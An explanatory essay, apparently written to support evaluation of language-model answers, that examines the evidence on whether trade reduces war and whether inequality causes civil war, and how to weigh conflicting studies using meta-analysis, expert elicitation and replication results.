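Earlier wars cause a similar problem, because they depress trade for years, and countries that have fought are more likely to fight again. A careful study therefore uses older trade figures and controls for past conflicts. Martin and colleagues used trade from four years earlier and controlled for conflicts in each of the previous 20 years.

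### When studies mean different things by interdependence

Oneal and Russett, who also defended the democratic peace, produced much of the best-known evidence that trade reduces conflict. But in *Economic Interdependence*, Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that extensive interdependence went with more militarized disputes, while low to moderate interdependence went with fewer. She studied 14,341 dyad-years between 1870 and 1938, which included 270 disputes and 14 wars. She found no effect on wars, though 14 wars are too few to rule one out.

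The two sides measured interdependence differently. Oneal and Russett divided a country's trade with its partner by its GDP, a measure called trade dependence. They then used the lower of the two countries' figures to represent the pair. Barbieri started from trade share, which is trade with the partner divided by the country's total trade. The two measures have a simple relationship:

trade with partner / GDP = (trade with partner / total trade) × (total trade / GDP)

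The last term is openness, which is a country's total trade divided by its GDP. Suppose a closed economy's total trade is worth 10% of its GDP, and half of that trade is with one neighbour. Its trade share with that neighbour is 50%, and its trade dependence is 5%. An open economy whose total trade is worth 80% of its GDP, with a fifth of that trade going to one neighbour, has a share of 20% and a dependence of 16%. The closed economy is therefore more tied to its neighbour than the open one is on Barbieri's measure, trade share, but less tied on Oneal and Russett's, trade dependence.

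Gartzke and Li (*Measure for Measure*, 2003) argued that this difference is enough to explain the conflicting results. In their analysis, disputes were more likely among pairs of countries with high trade shares and less likely among pairs with high trade dependence. Barbieri and Peters (*Measure for Mis-measure*, 2003) replied that Gartzke and Li had used measures incompatible with Barbieri's. Oneal (*Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits*, 2003) sided with Gartzke and Li and rejected trade share as a measure of interdependence. Hegre (*Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, 2005) found Gartzke and Li's formula very useful but thought some of their conclusions held only under very restrictive assumptions.

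The measure probably isn't the whole explanation. Morelli and Sonno also used a kind of trade share, dividing two countries' imports from each other by their total imports. But with later data and the same controls as Martin and colleagues, they found that pairs with a higher share had fewer disputes.

The choice of control variables also matters. Powerful states tend to trade a lot and to have many disputes, so a study that doesn't adjust for power can make trade look like a cause of conflict. *Power*, a re-examination of Barbieri's results, added a measure of each country's power to her models and found that interdependence restrained conflict after all. Martin and colleagues also note that she controlled for shared borders but not for distance.

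The choice of countries also affects the result. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Oneal and Russett first applied their critics' methods to data for 1950 to 1992 and found no relationship between trade and peace across all pairs of countries. The relationship appeared when they looked only at neighbours and pairs that included a major power, which account for most disputes. Bolivia and Nepal hardly trade and have nothing to fight about, and including thousands of pairs like them makes low trade look safe. Restricting the sample is therefore reasonable, but the result then applies only to countries with a realistic chance of fighting.

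### Estimating both effects at once

Some researchers have tried to deal with reverse causation by estimating both effects together. In simplified form, they use two equations:

conflict = *a* × trade + other causes of conflict

trade = *b* × conflict + other causes of trade

To estimate *a*, the effect of trade on conflict, researchers need something that affects conflict only by changing trade. Estimating *b*, the effect of conflict on trade, requires the reverse. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny used this approach and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Another team reached the same conclusion.

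Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, reanalysed the data from both studies. They found that one had left distance out of the equation for conflict and the other had not adequately controlled for the countries' size or power. Neighbours trade more and have more to fight about, so if a model leaves out distance, trade can appear to cause disputes that arise because countries are close together. When Hegre and colleagues corrected these problems, trade again appeared to reduce conflict.

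They also argue that leaders would be irrational to ignore trade if war harms it. This argument is weaker than their statistical one. A rational leader may accept the loss of trade because the war matters more, or because the country can sell its goods elsewhere. Mariya Grinberg found in 2021 that states often keep trading while at war, which makes the loss smaller.

Adding distance does not settle the question either. In a new study published earlier in 2010, Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins varied how they measured proximity, how they filled gaps in the trade data and what they counted as conflict. According to *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010), a press release from their publisher, different choices supported several different theories. Evidence that trade reduces conflict was "weak and inconsistent" however they modelled proximity, but evidence that conflict reduces trade was strong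 throughout.

Hegre and colleagues are right that distance and size belong in the equation for conflict. But an estimate deserves less confidence if it changes with reasonable choices about data and definitions. An answer can therefore state with much more confidence that war reduces trade than that trade reduces war.

*The Trading Peace*, a chapter from an online course, shows how easily the result can change. Its author tried four models on data for 1950 to 2014:

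- With trade dependence as Oneal and Russett measure it, more trade went with less conflict, but the result was not statistically significant.
- When the author only distinguished pairs that traded from pairs that didn't, those that traded fought significantly more.
- When the author ranked the trading pairs by their interdependence, the effect was tiny and not significant.
- When the author returned to the first measure but allowed each pair its own baseline risk, more trade went with significantly less conflict.

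The author calls this p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives the desired result) and advises readers not to take the findings too seriously.

### Trade with each other and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues offer a way for both sides to be partly right. In their theory, war breaks out because neither government knows how well the other expects to do in a war. Each has a reason to exaggerate its prospects to win concessions, and sometimes the talks fail. The probability that a dispute escalates is:

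P(escalation) = 1 − *D*² / (4*V*² *W*₁*W*₂)

Here *D* is how much better off the two countries together would be at peace than at war. *V* measures how uncertain each is about the other's prospects, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are what each can expect from a war. Trade between the two countries increases *D*, because they would lose that trade by fighting. If *D* doubles and nothing else changes, the chance of a peaceful settlement quadruples, provided it started below 25%. Trade with the rest of the world reduces *D*, because a country with many suppliers and customers loses less by fighting one of them.

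Their data for 1950 to 2000 fit both predictions, mainly for countries close to each other. For pairs less than 1,000 km apart, the model's estimate of the average chance of a military conflict in 2000, counting displays of force as well as fighting, is 4.46%. If trade within each pair had stayed at its 1970 level, the chance would have been 4.81%. If trade with the rest of the world had stayed at its 1970 level, it would have been 3.41%, and if both had, 3.67%. On these estimates, trade between two neighbours lowers their chance of conflict, but thirty years of globalization raised it. A user who asks whether "trade" prevents war could mean either, so the answer has to specify which trade it is about.

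The estimated effect of trade between two countries is less secure than that of their trade with the rest of the world. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, they could no longer distinguish the first effect from zero, but the second remained. They attribute this to errors in the trade data for countries that have fought each other. That is plausible, but they would also get this result if friendly countries simply trade more and fight less.

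They also used instrumental variables, factors that change trade but should not affect conflict in any other way. One was European tariff discounts for poorer countries, which depend mainly on poverty. They report that their results held up. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, used their published code and found values such as 5 and 8 for a variable that should only be 0, 1 or 2. After Ito corrected this, the tariff discounts did not predict trade as an instrument should, and the results for conflict were not significant.

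Using data for 1976 to 2014, Ito also failed to reproduce Martin and colleagues' main result. But Ito counted only uses of force and wars, whereas Martin and colleagues' main analysis also included displays of force. When Martin and colleagues used the narrower definition, they found no significant effect of trade between the two countries in a pair either, so the definition of conflict may explain that part of the disagreement. However, they still found a significant effect of trade with the rest of the world under the narrower definition, while Ito did not.

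Ito's own analysis suggests that trade reduces disputes mainly between democracies. For them, the coefficient implies that doubling trade lowers the yearly chance of a dispute by roughly 0.03 percentage points. This effect is modest, given that disputes occurred in 0.44% of observations across all pairs. Ito found no significant effect between two authoritarian states, and attributes the difference to voters and firms, who can punish a democratic government for fighting an important trading partner. To guard against reverse causation, Ito used earlier trade figures and dropped cases with three or more consecutive years of disputes, but neither step removes every confounder that changes over time.

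Democracy Action Lab reports another pair of findings that seem to conflict but could both be true. Katja Kleinberg and colleagues found that countries have less incentive for conflict when they spread their other trade across many partners, while Martin and colleagues found that more trade with the rest of the world makes conflict more likely. The first finding is about how concentrated that trade is, and the second is about how much of it there is.

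Trade between two countries probably makes them somewhat less likely to have a dispute, at least if they are neighbours or both democracies. The effect could be small, and part of the association certainly comes from conflict reducing trade. The evidence on full-scale war is even thinner. When Martin and colleagues counted only wars, their estimate for trade between two countries had the same sign but was about a third as precise.

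### Financial openness is a different cause

In 2007, Erik Gartzke argued that capitalism explains the peace between democracies, a theory often called the capitalist peace. As Democracy Action Lab summarises it, rich countries hold much of their wealth in forms that an invader can't easily seize, and open financial markets give them other ways to settle disputes. The theory involves development and finance as well as trade, so evidence for it does not show that trade alone prevents war.

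Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced Gartzke's result to three choices. Gartzke left out everything before 1966 and some observations involving communist countries, controlled for region, and, in Dafoe's view, adjusted for time incorrectly. The sample matters because communist countries restricted the movement of capital, so leaving many of them out removes some of the most useful comparisons. Missing data make this hard to avoid. Imai and Lo, for example, had no figures on financial openness for the 1950s.

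The Cold War is another possible confounder. Duck of Minerva's *Commercial Peace Update* (2005) quotes a reader who pointed out that the data on economic freedom covered 1970 to 1995, when trade policies largely followed Cold War alliances. The reader argued that Greece and Turkey backed away from war several times because they feared the United States, not the financial markets.

Dafoe's criticisms are good reasons to doubt that capitalism explains away the democratic peace, but they do not show that financial openness has no effect of its own. Writing that he "refuted the capitalist peace" would confuse the two claims.

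### What 1914 and 2022 can show

Many people know the subject through one or two famous wars. Duck of Minerva called "World War I" the "three-word answer" to the claim that trade causes peace. Britain and Germany traded heavily in 1913 and were at war a year later. Since 2022, people have made the same argument using Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

A single war between trading partners refutes the claim that trading partners never fight, but it is very weak evidence against the claim that trade makes war less likely. Suppose neighbours who trade heavily would have a 2 in 1,000 chance of going to war each year if trade had no effect, and trade halves this to 1 in 1,000. Among 50 such pairs over a century, the chance of at least one war is over 99% with or without that effect, so we should expect a counterexample even if trade does reduce the risk.

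Defenders of the theory have tried to explain 1914. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that the states that started the war depended little on trade with each other, and that the more interdependent powers joined later. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney argue that trade had grown because transport became cheaper, while many governments still protected their own industries. Exporters who wanted peace may therefore have had less political influence than the volume of trade suggests. Both explanations are reasonable, but all four scholars knew how the war had started when they proposed them. The explanations would be more convincing if they also predicted which other crises led to war.

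Ukraine shows how reverse causation can mislead even in a single example. By 2022, Russia and Ukraine traded much less than they had a decade earlier, largely because Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and fighting had begun in eastern Ukraine. The 2022 invasion therefore gives little support to the theory that trade prevents war, even though it followed a fall in trade. The better test is 2014, when Russia seized Crimea even though the two countries still traded heavily and Ukrainian factories supplied engines for Russian military helicopters.

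The commercial peace predicts less conflict between countries that trade with each other. Some people cite Europe's purchases of Russian gas as evidence against it because they did not stop the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia did not attack its main European customers. Trade with third countries could even have made the invasion easier, if Russia expected to keep selling to them. Historians would need records of what Russian leaders expected to lose to find out whether it did. Such records could show how trade affected this decision, which statistics on thousands of pairs of countries cannot do, but they would not show how often trade prevents war elsewhere.

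## Checking what was measured: does inequality lead to civil war?

Aristotle counted inequality among the causes of revolution, and in 1973 the economist Amartya Sen called the relation between inequality and rebellion close. But the best-known statistical studies of the early 2000s found that countries with a wide gap between rich and poor were no more prone to civil war than others. About a decade later, researchers using new data reported that inequality raised the risk.

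The earlier studies measured inequality between individuals, and the later ones between ethnic groups, so both results could be true, even though a chatbot could present them as a stalemate. The third step towards an accurate answer is therefore to check whether studies that seem to disagree measured the same thing.

### Two countries with the same Gini index

The early studies relied on the Gini index, which measures vertical inequality (inequality among individuals or households). It runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything. It equals the average income gap between two randomly chosen people divided by twice the average income.

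In each of two hypothetical countries, half the people earn 5 and half earn 15, and the average income is 10. Two randomly chosen people have the same income half the time and differ by 10 the other half, so the average gap is 5. The Gini index is therefore 5 / (2 × 10) = 0.25 in both countries.

Each country also has two ethnic groups of equal size. In Country A, half of each group earns 5 and half earns 15. In Country B, everyone in one group earns 5 and everyone in the other earns 15. Horizontal inequality (inequality between groups) is therefore zero in Country A and large in Country B (Table 4).

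| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average incomes of the two groups | 10 and 10 | 5 and 15 |
| National average divided by the poorer group's average | 1 | 2 |

Frances Stewart, the economist who did most to establish the distinction, argues that it matters because most civil wars are fought between organised groups. Poor people in Country B share an identity, may live in the same region and can blame the other group for their poverty. In Country A, poor people would have to organise across ethnic lines and against richer members of their own group. Stewart's definition also covers political, social and cultural gaps, such as exclusion from government or unequal schooling.

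Other scholars would worry about Country A. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray argue that ethnic conflict takes both money and fighters, and that a group with rich and poor members can supply both.

### What the early studies found

Lichbach (1989), in *An Evaluation of "Does Economic Inequality Breed Political Conflict?" Studies*, reviewed about 25 years of research and found that some studies showed inequality increasing political conflict, some showed it reducing conflict and others showed no effect. The studies he cited covered outcomes as different as government control in South Vietnam and riots in American cities, so they would probably have disagreed even with perfect data. Lichbach blamed the contradictions on statisticians, mathematical modellers and theorists working separately. The Pardee Center's *Economic Inequality and Political Conflict*, a help page for a global forecasting model,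 still quotes his conclusion that nobody had found a robust law when explaining that the model leaves the relationship out.

Two later studies looked only at civil war. In 2003, Fearon and Laitin analysed wars that began between 1945 and 1999, using 6,327 country-years in their main model. The effect of the Gini index was not close to significant, whether they tested it alone or with other variables. Income per person mattered much more. A country where it was $1,000 lower had 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year.

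Fearon and Laitin argue that a civil war needs few rebels, often hundreds or a few thousand. A force that small can survive without broad support if it can hide in mountains from a state too weak to find it. Grievances may help rebels recruit, but they are so common that they cannot explain why one country has a war and another does not.

In *Greed and grievance in civil war*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) reached a similar conclusion from 79 wars between 1960 and 1999. They divided each country's history into five-year periods and compared those in which a war began with those that stayed peaceful. The average Gini index was 0.410 before wars and 0.406 in peaceful periods. They attributed most of the difference in risk to opportunities for rebellion, such as raw materials that rebels could sell and young men with little income to lose by fighting.

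The finding about raw materials soon appeared in the *Economist*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*, as James Fearon notes in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*. He also found that small changes to the sample and recovering missing data undermined it. Collier and Hoeffler also revised parts of their work. With Dominic Rohner, they later described a new analysis as "replicating, overturning, and extending" their earlier results (Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner, 2009). A model trained on the press coverage could easily miss both Fearon's criticism and these revisions.

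### What "no significant effect" means

Collier and Hoeffler found no clear effect of inequality on civil war, but their result does not show that inequality has no effect. In their model of grievances, the coefficient for the Gini index was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.018. (The size of the standard error suggests that they scaled the index from 0 to 100.) The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.02 to 0.05. For a country whose Gini index is ten points higher, this range corresponds to anything from 18% lower odds of civil war to 65% higher odds.

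Missing data make this worse. When Collier and Hoeffler added income inequality to their model, the sample fell from 850 five-year periods and 59 wars to 604 periods and 41 wars. Their combined model of opportunity and grievance kept only 32 wars. Fearon and Laitin had Gini data for only 108 countries, and they filled gaps in the data for many of these by interpolation. They claimed only that there appeared to be "no powerful cross-national relationship", a caution that summaries often omit.

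The gaps are unlikely to be random, because governments fighting civil wars rarely survey household income. Østby (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Political Violence*, compares relying on the available data to the joke about a man who drops his key in the dark and looks under a lamppost because the light is better there. If the data are missing mainly for unequal countries at war, the remaining cases will make inequality look less dangerous than it is.

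### Comparing groups

Case studies had long suggested that inequality mattered, and Østby wanted to know whether those cases were unusual or the statistical studies had measured the wrong thing. In *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict* (2008), she argued that the statistical studies' conclusions were premature because they neglected groups. She used household surveys from fewer than 40 developing countries to compare ethnic groups within each country. Social gaps between groups, such as unequal schooling, were associated with a higher risk of conflict, but the evidence for economic gaps was weaker.

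To cover the whole world, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, replaced surveys with maps. One map divided the world into squares of one degree of latitude and longitude, with an estimate of economic output in each for 1990. Another showed where ethnic groups lived. Cederman and colleagues laid the second map over the first, added up the output in each group's territory and divided it by the group's population.

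They then compared each group's income per person, *g*, with the national average, *G*:

inequality = [ln(*g*/*G*)]²

The score is zero for a group at the national average and rises as a group becomes poorer or richer. Their main models cover 3,967 group-years between 1991 and 2005, in which 42 conflicts began. They counted a group as fighting if a rebel organisation claimed to act for it and recruited a significant number of its members.

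Both poorer and richer groups fought more often than groups near the national average. The coefficient for inequality in the model was 1.73. The poorer group in Country B earns half the national average, so its inequality score is (ln 0.5)² ≈ 0.48, and its odds of entering a civil war are e^(1.73 × 0.48) ≈ 2.3 times those of a group at the average. The richer group earns 1.5 times the average, and its odds are about 1.3 times those of a group at the average. After adjusting for income, groups with no share in central government had about 3.2 times the odds of those with a share.

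These figures are less precise than they look. Cederman and colleagues left out groups of fewer than 500,000 people, because the squares were too large to measure such small groups' income reliably. This was reasonable, but it raised the coefficient from 0.67 to about 1.75. With the lower coefficient, the odds for the poorer group in Country B would be only 1.4 times as high. The data can also miss inequality. Myanmar's borderlands are much poorer than its centre, but the map shows little difference between them.

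War could have made the groups poor, but when Cederman and colleagues dropped the groups that were already fighting in 1990, the coefficient hardly changed. This suggests that wars already under way in 1990 don't explain the result, though earlier wars could still have left some regions poor and hostile to the government.

### Different kinds of inequality and different kinds of war

A study of groups can't be compared directly with a study of countries. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) therefore tested both kinds of inequality in the same model, using 5,219 country-years from 1960 to 2005. It measured economic inequality between groups by dividing the national average income by that of the poorest group, as in the last row of Table 4. It measured political inequality by the size of the largest ethnic group that faced discrimination, relative to the combined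 size of that group and the groups in power.

The Gini index had no clear effect on civil war in general, but both group measures did. The coefficient for the poorest group's gap was 0.321, so the odds of a new conflict would be about 1.4 times as high in Country B as in Country A (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 1.7).

Buhaug and colleagues then separated the conflicts by type. Table 5 shows which measures had a statistically significant effect on each.

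| Measure of inequality | Ethnic conflict over territory | Ethnic conflict over the government | Non-ethnic conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | No clear effect | No clear effect | Higher risk |
| Gap between the poorest group and the national average | Higher risk | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Size of the largest group facing discrimination | No clear effect | Higher risk | No clear effect |

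This pattern makes sense because a small, poor minority has little chance of capturing the state, so it is more likely to seek independence, as many Chechens did in Russia. A large group shut out of power has more reason to fight for control of the government. Class differences could matter in non-ethnic revolutions, which would explain why studies that combine all civil wars find so little effect of the Gini index.

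That last result is tentative. Buhaug and colleagues counted any conflict between a state and rebels that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year, while Collier and Hoeffler required 1,000. The low threshold lets in some odd cases, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the data set lists as a civil conflict over the government of the United States because the Pentagon was a government target. When Buhaug and colleagues switched to Fearon and Laitin's list of larger wars, the two main results for groups held, but the Gini index no longer had a significant effect on non-ethnic wars.

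Other forms of violence may follow yet another pattern. Fjelde and Østby (2014) studied communal conflict in sub-Saharan Africa, in which groups fight each other rather than the state. Both vertical and horizontal inequality were associated with more communal conflict. A user who asks whether inequality causes "violence" could therefore get a different answer from one who asks about civil war.

### Grievance, opportunity and exclusion

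Cederman and colleagues present their results as evidence that grievances matter. They argue that if grievances were too common to matter, there should be no statistical link between group inequality and war. This is a good reply to the claim that every society is equally aggrieved, but it doesn't show that resentment drives people to fight, because they didn't measure resentment.

Opportunity could also explain some of these results. A group much poorer than the national average often lives far from the capital, where the state is weak and young men have few jobs other than fighting. A rich group can afford weapons. In their main models, Cederman and colleagues adjust for national income but not for how remote or mountainous each group's homeland is. They did test whether oil money explained the violence among rich groups, and the effect of wealth became larger when they left oil out.

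The evidence for opportunity is just as hard to interpret. Low income makes recruits cheaper, but poor people may also be angry about being poor, as Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge. Fearon and Laitin instead take low income as a sign that the police and army are weak. If a model writes that researchers have shown that "greed, not grievance" causes civil war, it presents one interpretation of these data as a finding.

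Researchers also disagree about whether economic and political inequality strengthen each other's effects. Østby's *Horizontal Inequalities, Political Environment and Civil Conflict* studied 55 developing countries and found that regional gaps were especially dangerous when combined with political exclusion. Cederman and colleagues found that each raised the risk separately, with no clear sign that one strengthened the other's effect. Buhaug and colleagues found no consistent evidence of such an interaction either. Reverse causation is also a problem, since a government may exclude a group because it already expects the group to rebel.

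Including every ethnic group in government may not bring peace. In Buhaug and colleagues' data, countries where ethnic groups shared power had more ethnic conflicts over the government. Sharing power could encourage factions to fight for a larger share, but countries may also share power because their groups are already close to fighting.

All these studies measure actual inequality, but people act on the inequality they believe exists. The two groups in Country A have equal incomes, but if a politician convinces one that the other is richer, its members may feel as wronged as the poor group in Country B. A poor group may also not know how far behind it is, or may not blame the government. Collier and Hoeffler use the possibility of mistaken grievances to argue that grievances explain little, but it could also mean that the data miss some of the grievances that matter. Researchers can ask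 people in surveys how their group compares with others, but someone who answers after the fighting starts may be describing a belief that the war created.

### Which results survive a change of model

Researchers have proposed so many causes of civil war that some will look significant by chance. In 2006, Håvard Hegre and Nicholas Sambanis tested 88 variables from earlier studies. They kept a few standard factors, such as income and population, in every model, then estimated the effect of each remaining variable many times with different combinations of controls. A result that appeared only with one set of controls did not count as robust.

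The results that held up for armed conflict within states mostly concerned a country's general condition: a large population, low income, slow growth, recent political instability, partly democratic institutions, a small army, rough terrain, and neighbours that were at war or undemocratic. Many other variables from published studies did not hold up. The result for ethnic diversity depended on the definition of conflict. Diversity was associated with smaller conflicts but not clearly with large civil wars, and Buhaug and colleagues later found the same pattern.

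The evidence on group inequality holds up in some tests of this kind but not in others. The poorest group's gap still mattered when Buhaug and colleagues changed the list of wars. When they left out the most unequal cases (Argentina, Russia and, in some years, Thailand), its overall effect shrank considerably, but its effect on conflicts over territory grew stronger. A single Gini-style index of inequality among all of a country's groups had no significant effect on any type of conflict. They take this to mean that what matters is having one very poor group. That may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

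The finding about rich groups is weaker. Cederman and colleagues can point to Slovenia and Croatia, two of the wealthiest parts of Yugoslavia, which broke away in 1991. But Buhaug and colleagues found no sign that having a rich group raised a country's risk of civil war, even for ethnic conflicts over territory.

*Horizontal inequality and armed conflict* (Hillesund, Bahgat and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the wider literature and found "solid support" for the claim that economic and political inequality makes violence more likely among relatively deprived groups. Experts on climate and conflict agree that such gaps matter and, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), judged them substantially more influential than climate. A large gap between a poor ethnic group and the rest of a country probably raises the risk of civil war, though it is less certain how much or why. The evidence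 that inequality among individuals has an effect is weak, but the data are too poor to rule one out.

### Why a significant cause may predict little

Even a robust result may be of little use for predicting wars. In 2010, Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke examined the models of Fearon and Laitin and of Collier and Hoeffler. They removed one variable at a time and checked how much worse the predictions became. Removing several of the statistically significant variables made almost no difference, and much of the models' predictive power came from income and population. When a war counted as predicted only if its estimated probability exceeded 50%, Fearon and Laitin's model predicted none of the wars, even in the data used to build it.

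This is partly because wars are rare. Suppose a group with the national average income and a share in government has a 0.5% chance of entering a civil war in a given year. By Cederman and colleagues' estimates, an excluded group with half that income has about 7.4 times the odds (2.3 × 3.2). That is a very large effect, but it raises the yearly risk to only about 3.6%, so peace is still the best guess for any single year.

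Buhaug and colleagues used data up to 1999 to build two models, one with the Gini index and ethnic diversity and the other with the group measures. They then used each model to predict which of 130 countries would have a new conflict between 2000 and 2009. They converted each country's yearly risk *p* into a risk for the decade, 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and predicted a conflict if this was at least 50%, which requires a yearly risk of at least about 6.7%. Table 6 compares the results with a forecast of no new conflict in any country.

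| Forecast | Conflicts predicted, out of 26 | False alarms | Countries classified correctly, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index and ethnic diversity | 4 | 10 | 98 |
| Group measures | 8 | 9 | 103 |
| Peace everywhere | 0 | 0 | 104 |

The group measures predicted twice as many conflicts, but still only 8 of the 26, or 31%. (The article's text gives 44%, which is 8 divided by the 18 missed conflicts.) Forecasting peace for every country classified slightly more countries correctly, though it would be useless as a warning.

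A fairer comparison, without the 50% cut-off, is how often each model gives a higher risk to a country that had a new conflict than to one that did not. The model with group measures does so 76% of the time and the other model 73%, while guessing would give 50%. The improvement is small, and it comes from the political and economic measures together, so it can't all be due to income gaps.

A cause can be important even if it predicts poorly. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never develop it. So "Does inequality cause civil war?" and "Will this unequal country have a civil war?" need different answers. The answer to the second should start with how often conflicts occur (one in five of these countries had one over the decade), and then consider factors such as income, recent fighting and whether the government excludes a large ethnic group.

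## Establishing what the research supports and what experts believe

The fourth step is to build a reference distribution, so that developers can score a model's answer for accuracy. This distribution is the spread of positions drawn from evidence or experts. For the claim that trade prevents war, it might show how strong the best studies are, and that some specialists think the claim is 80% likely to be true while others think it is 30% likely.

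The evidence and the experts' beliefs need separate entries because specialists can be wrong about their own field, and a developer who reads the studies without their help can be wrong about it too. Table 7 compares four ways to fill in the entries.

| Source | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Counting papers | How often researchers publish each result | Many papers share the same data, and null results often go unpublished |
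| Meta-analysis or systematic review | The overall result of all studies that meet set criteria | It can combine studies of different things, and it keeps any bias they share |
| Survey of a profession | How common a belief is among those who reply | Most people don't reply, and many who do work on other subjects |
| Structured expert elicitation | What a few specialists believe after reviewing the evidence, and how sure they are | The result depends on who takes part, and it takes a lot of time |

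### Counting papers

The simplest method is to count the papers on each side. A model does something similar if it repeats whichever conclusion appears most often in its training text.

Counting papers can mislead in both directions. Suppose 100 teams test an effect that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, about five will find a statistically significant effect by chance. If journals publish all five but only five of the other 95, half of the published papers will report an effect. Now suppose the effect is real, but each study has only a 40% chance of detecting it. Even if journals publish everything, about 60 of the 100 papers will report no clear effect, and a reader who sides with the majority will reject a true claim.

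Publication bias is the tendency to publish significant results more readily than null ones. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 89.6% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant. Even if every effect that researchers tested were real and every study had an 80% chance of detecting it, only about 80% of results would be significant, so many null results are probably missing from the literature.

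Publication bias may be weaker in a famous dispute, where a null result is newsworthy. Journals did publish studies in which the associations of democracy and trade with peace disappeared. But no one knows how many analyses researchers ran and never wrote up.

### Combining studies

In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance how to search for studies and which ones to include. A meta-analysis then combines the estimates, usually giving more weight to the precise ones. If study *i* has estimate *b*ᵢ and standard error *s*ᵢ, the combined estimate is:

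Σ(*b*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*s*ᵢ²)

Suppose one study estimates an effect of −0.8 with a standard error of 0.4, and another estimates −0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. The second gets 16 times the weight, so the combined estimate is about −0.24.

Combining studies helps when each is too small to detect an effect by itself, but not when they share a flaw. If none of them accounts for settled borders, for example, adding more studies will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

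A meta-analysis can also combine results that are too different to average. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, note that earlier syntheses on climate and conflict covered outcomes with very different causes, ranging from suicide and domestic violence to wars between countries. Averaging Barbieri's results for trade share with Oneal and Russett's for trade dependence would have the same problem.

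Many reviews are neither systematic nor statistical, and their authors choose what to discuss. The Democracy Action Lab brief, for example, left out several important criticisms of the democratic peace. Scientific American's *Perpetual Peace* quotes a 2014 review in which Håvard Hegre concluded that the lower risk of conflict between democracies "holds up". His judgement as a specialist supports the pattern but doesn't settle its cause. Hegre has also taken part in these debates, defending the commercial peace with Oneal and Russett, so a developer should read his review alongside one by a critic.

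### How far to trust one published finding

The largest test of published social science so far is a programme called SCORE, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They examined papers from 2009 to 2018 and published the main results in April 2026. They asked three questions:

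- Does the same analysis of the same data give the same result? Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, could get data from the authors of only 144 of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers they tested, including some whose data they rebuilt from other sources, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.
- Do other reasonable analyses of the same data agree? Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the new analyses gave nearly the same numerical result, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.
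- Does the finding hold in different data? Tyner and colleagues found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 of 274 claims (55%). When they gave each paper equal weight, the rate was 49%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

The replication rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest definition required the original estimate to lie within the replication's confidence interval, so a real but smaller effect could count as a failure. The most generous definition combined the old and new data, so the original positive result helped the claim pass. A model that tells users "half of social science is false" is therefore misreporting these results.

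*One question, many answers.* Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest showed no clear effect. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in total. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. (The article gives the share in support as 28.5%, but 23 of 89 is 25.8%.)

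Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common choices the teams made, such as which variables to include. These choices and the teams' characteristics left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Expertise and prior beliefs explained very little, so a developer can't resolve the disagreement by trusting only the most experienced or neutral authors. The disagreement was also partly due to wording, because teams that "rejected" the hypothesis had often found only inconclusive evidence.

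This case probably resembles research on war more than a typical SCORE paper does, because the teams estimated the effect of a national condition across only 31 countries, without an experiment.

How much a single significant result should count as evidence depends partly on how researchers chose which analysis to report. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and have a 60% chance of detecting each true effect. With a 5% false-positive rate, they would find 120 true effects and 40 false ones, so 75% of their significant results would be true. If they try several analyses and report the most striking result, the false-positive rate might rise to 20%. They would then report 160 false effects alongside the same 120 true ones, and only 43% of their significant results would be true.

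A second significant result would raise this to 90% if it came from new data and the researchers had chosen their analysis in advance. A second result from the same data would add much less, because if the first result was false, whatever produced it could also produce the second.

These replication rates don't transfer directly to war. Researchers can't rerun past wars, so to replicate a study they have to use later years, older records or a different list of conflicts. Because wars are rare, new data accumulate slowly. Tyner and colleagues did use existing data for 66 of their 164 papers, and 51% of those replicated, but suitable data are easier to find for a study of voters than for a study of world wars.

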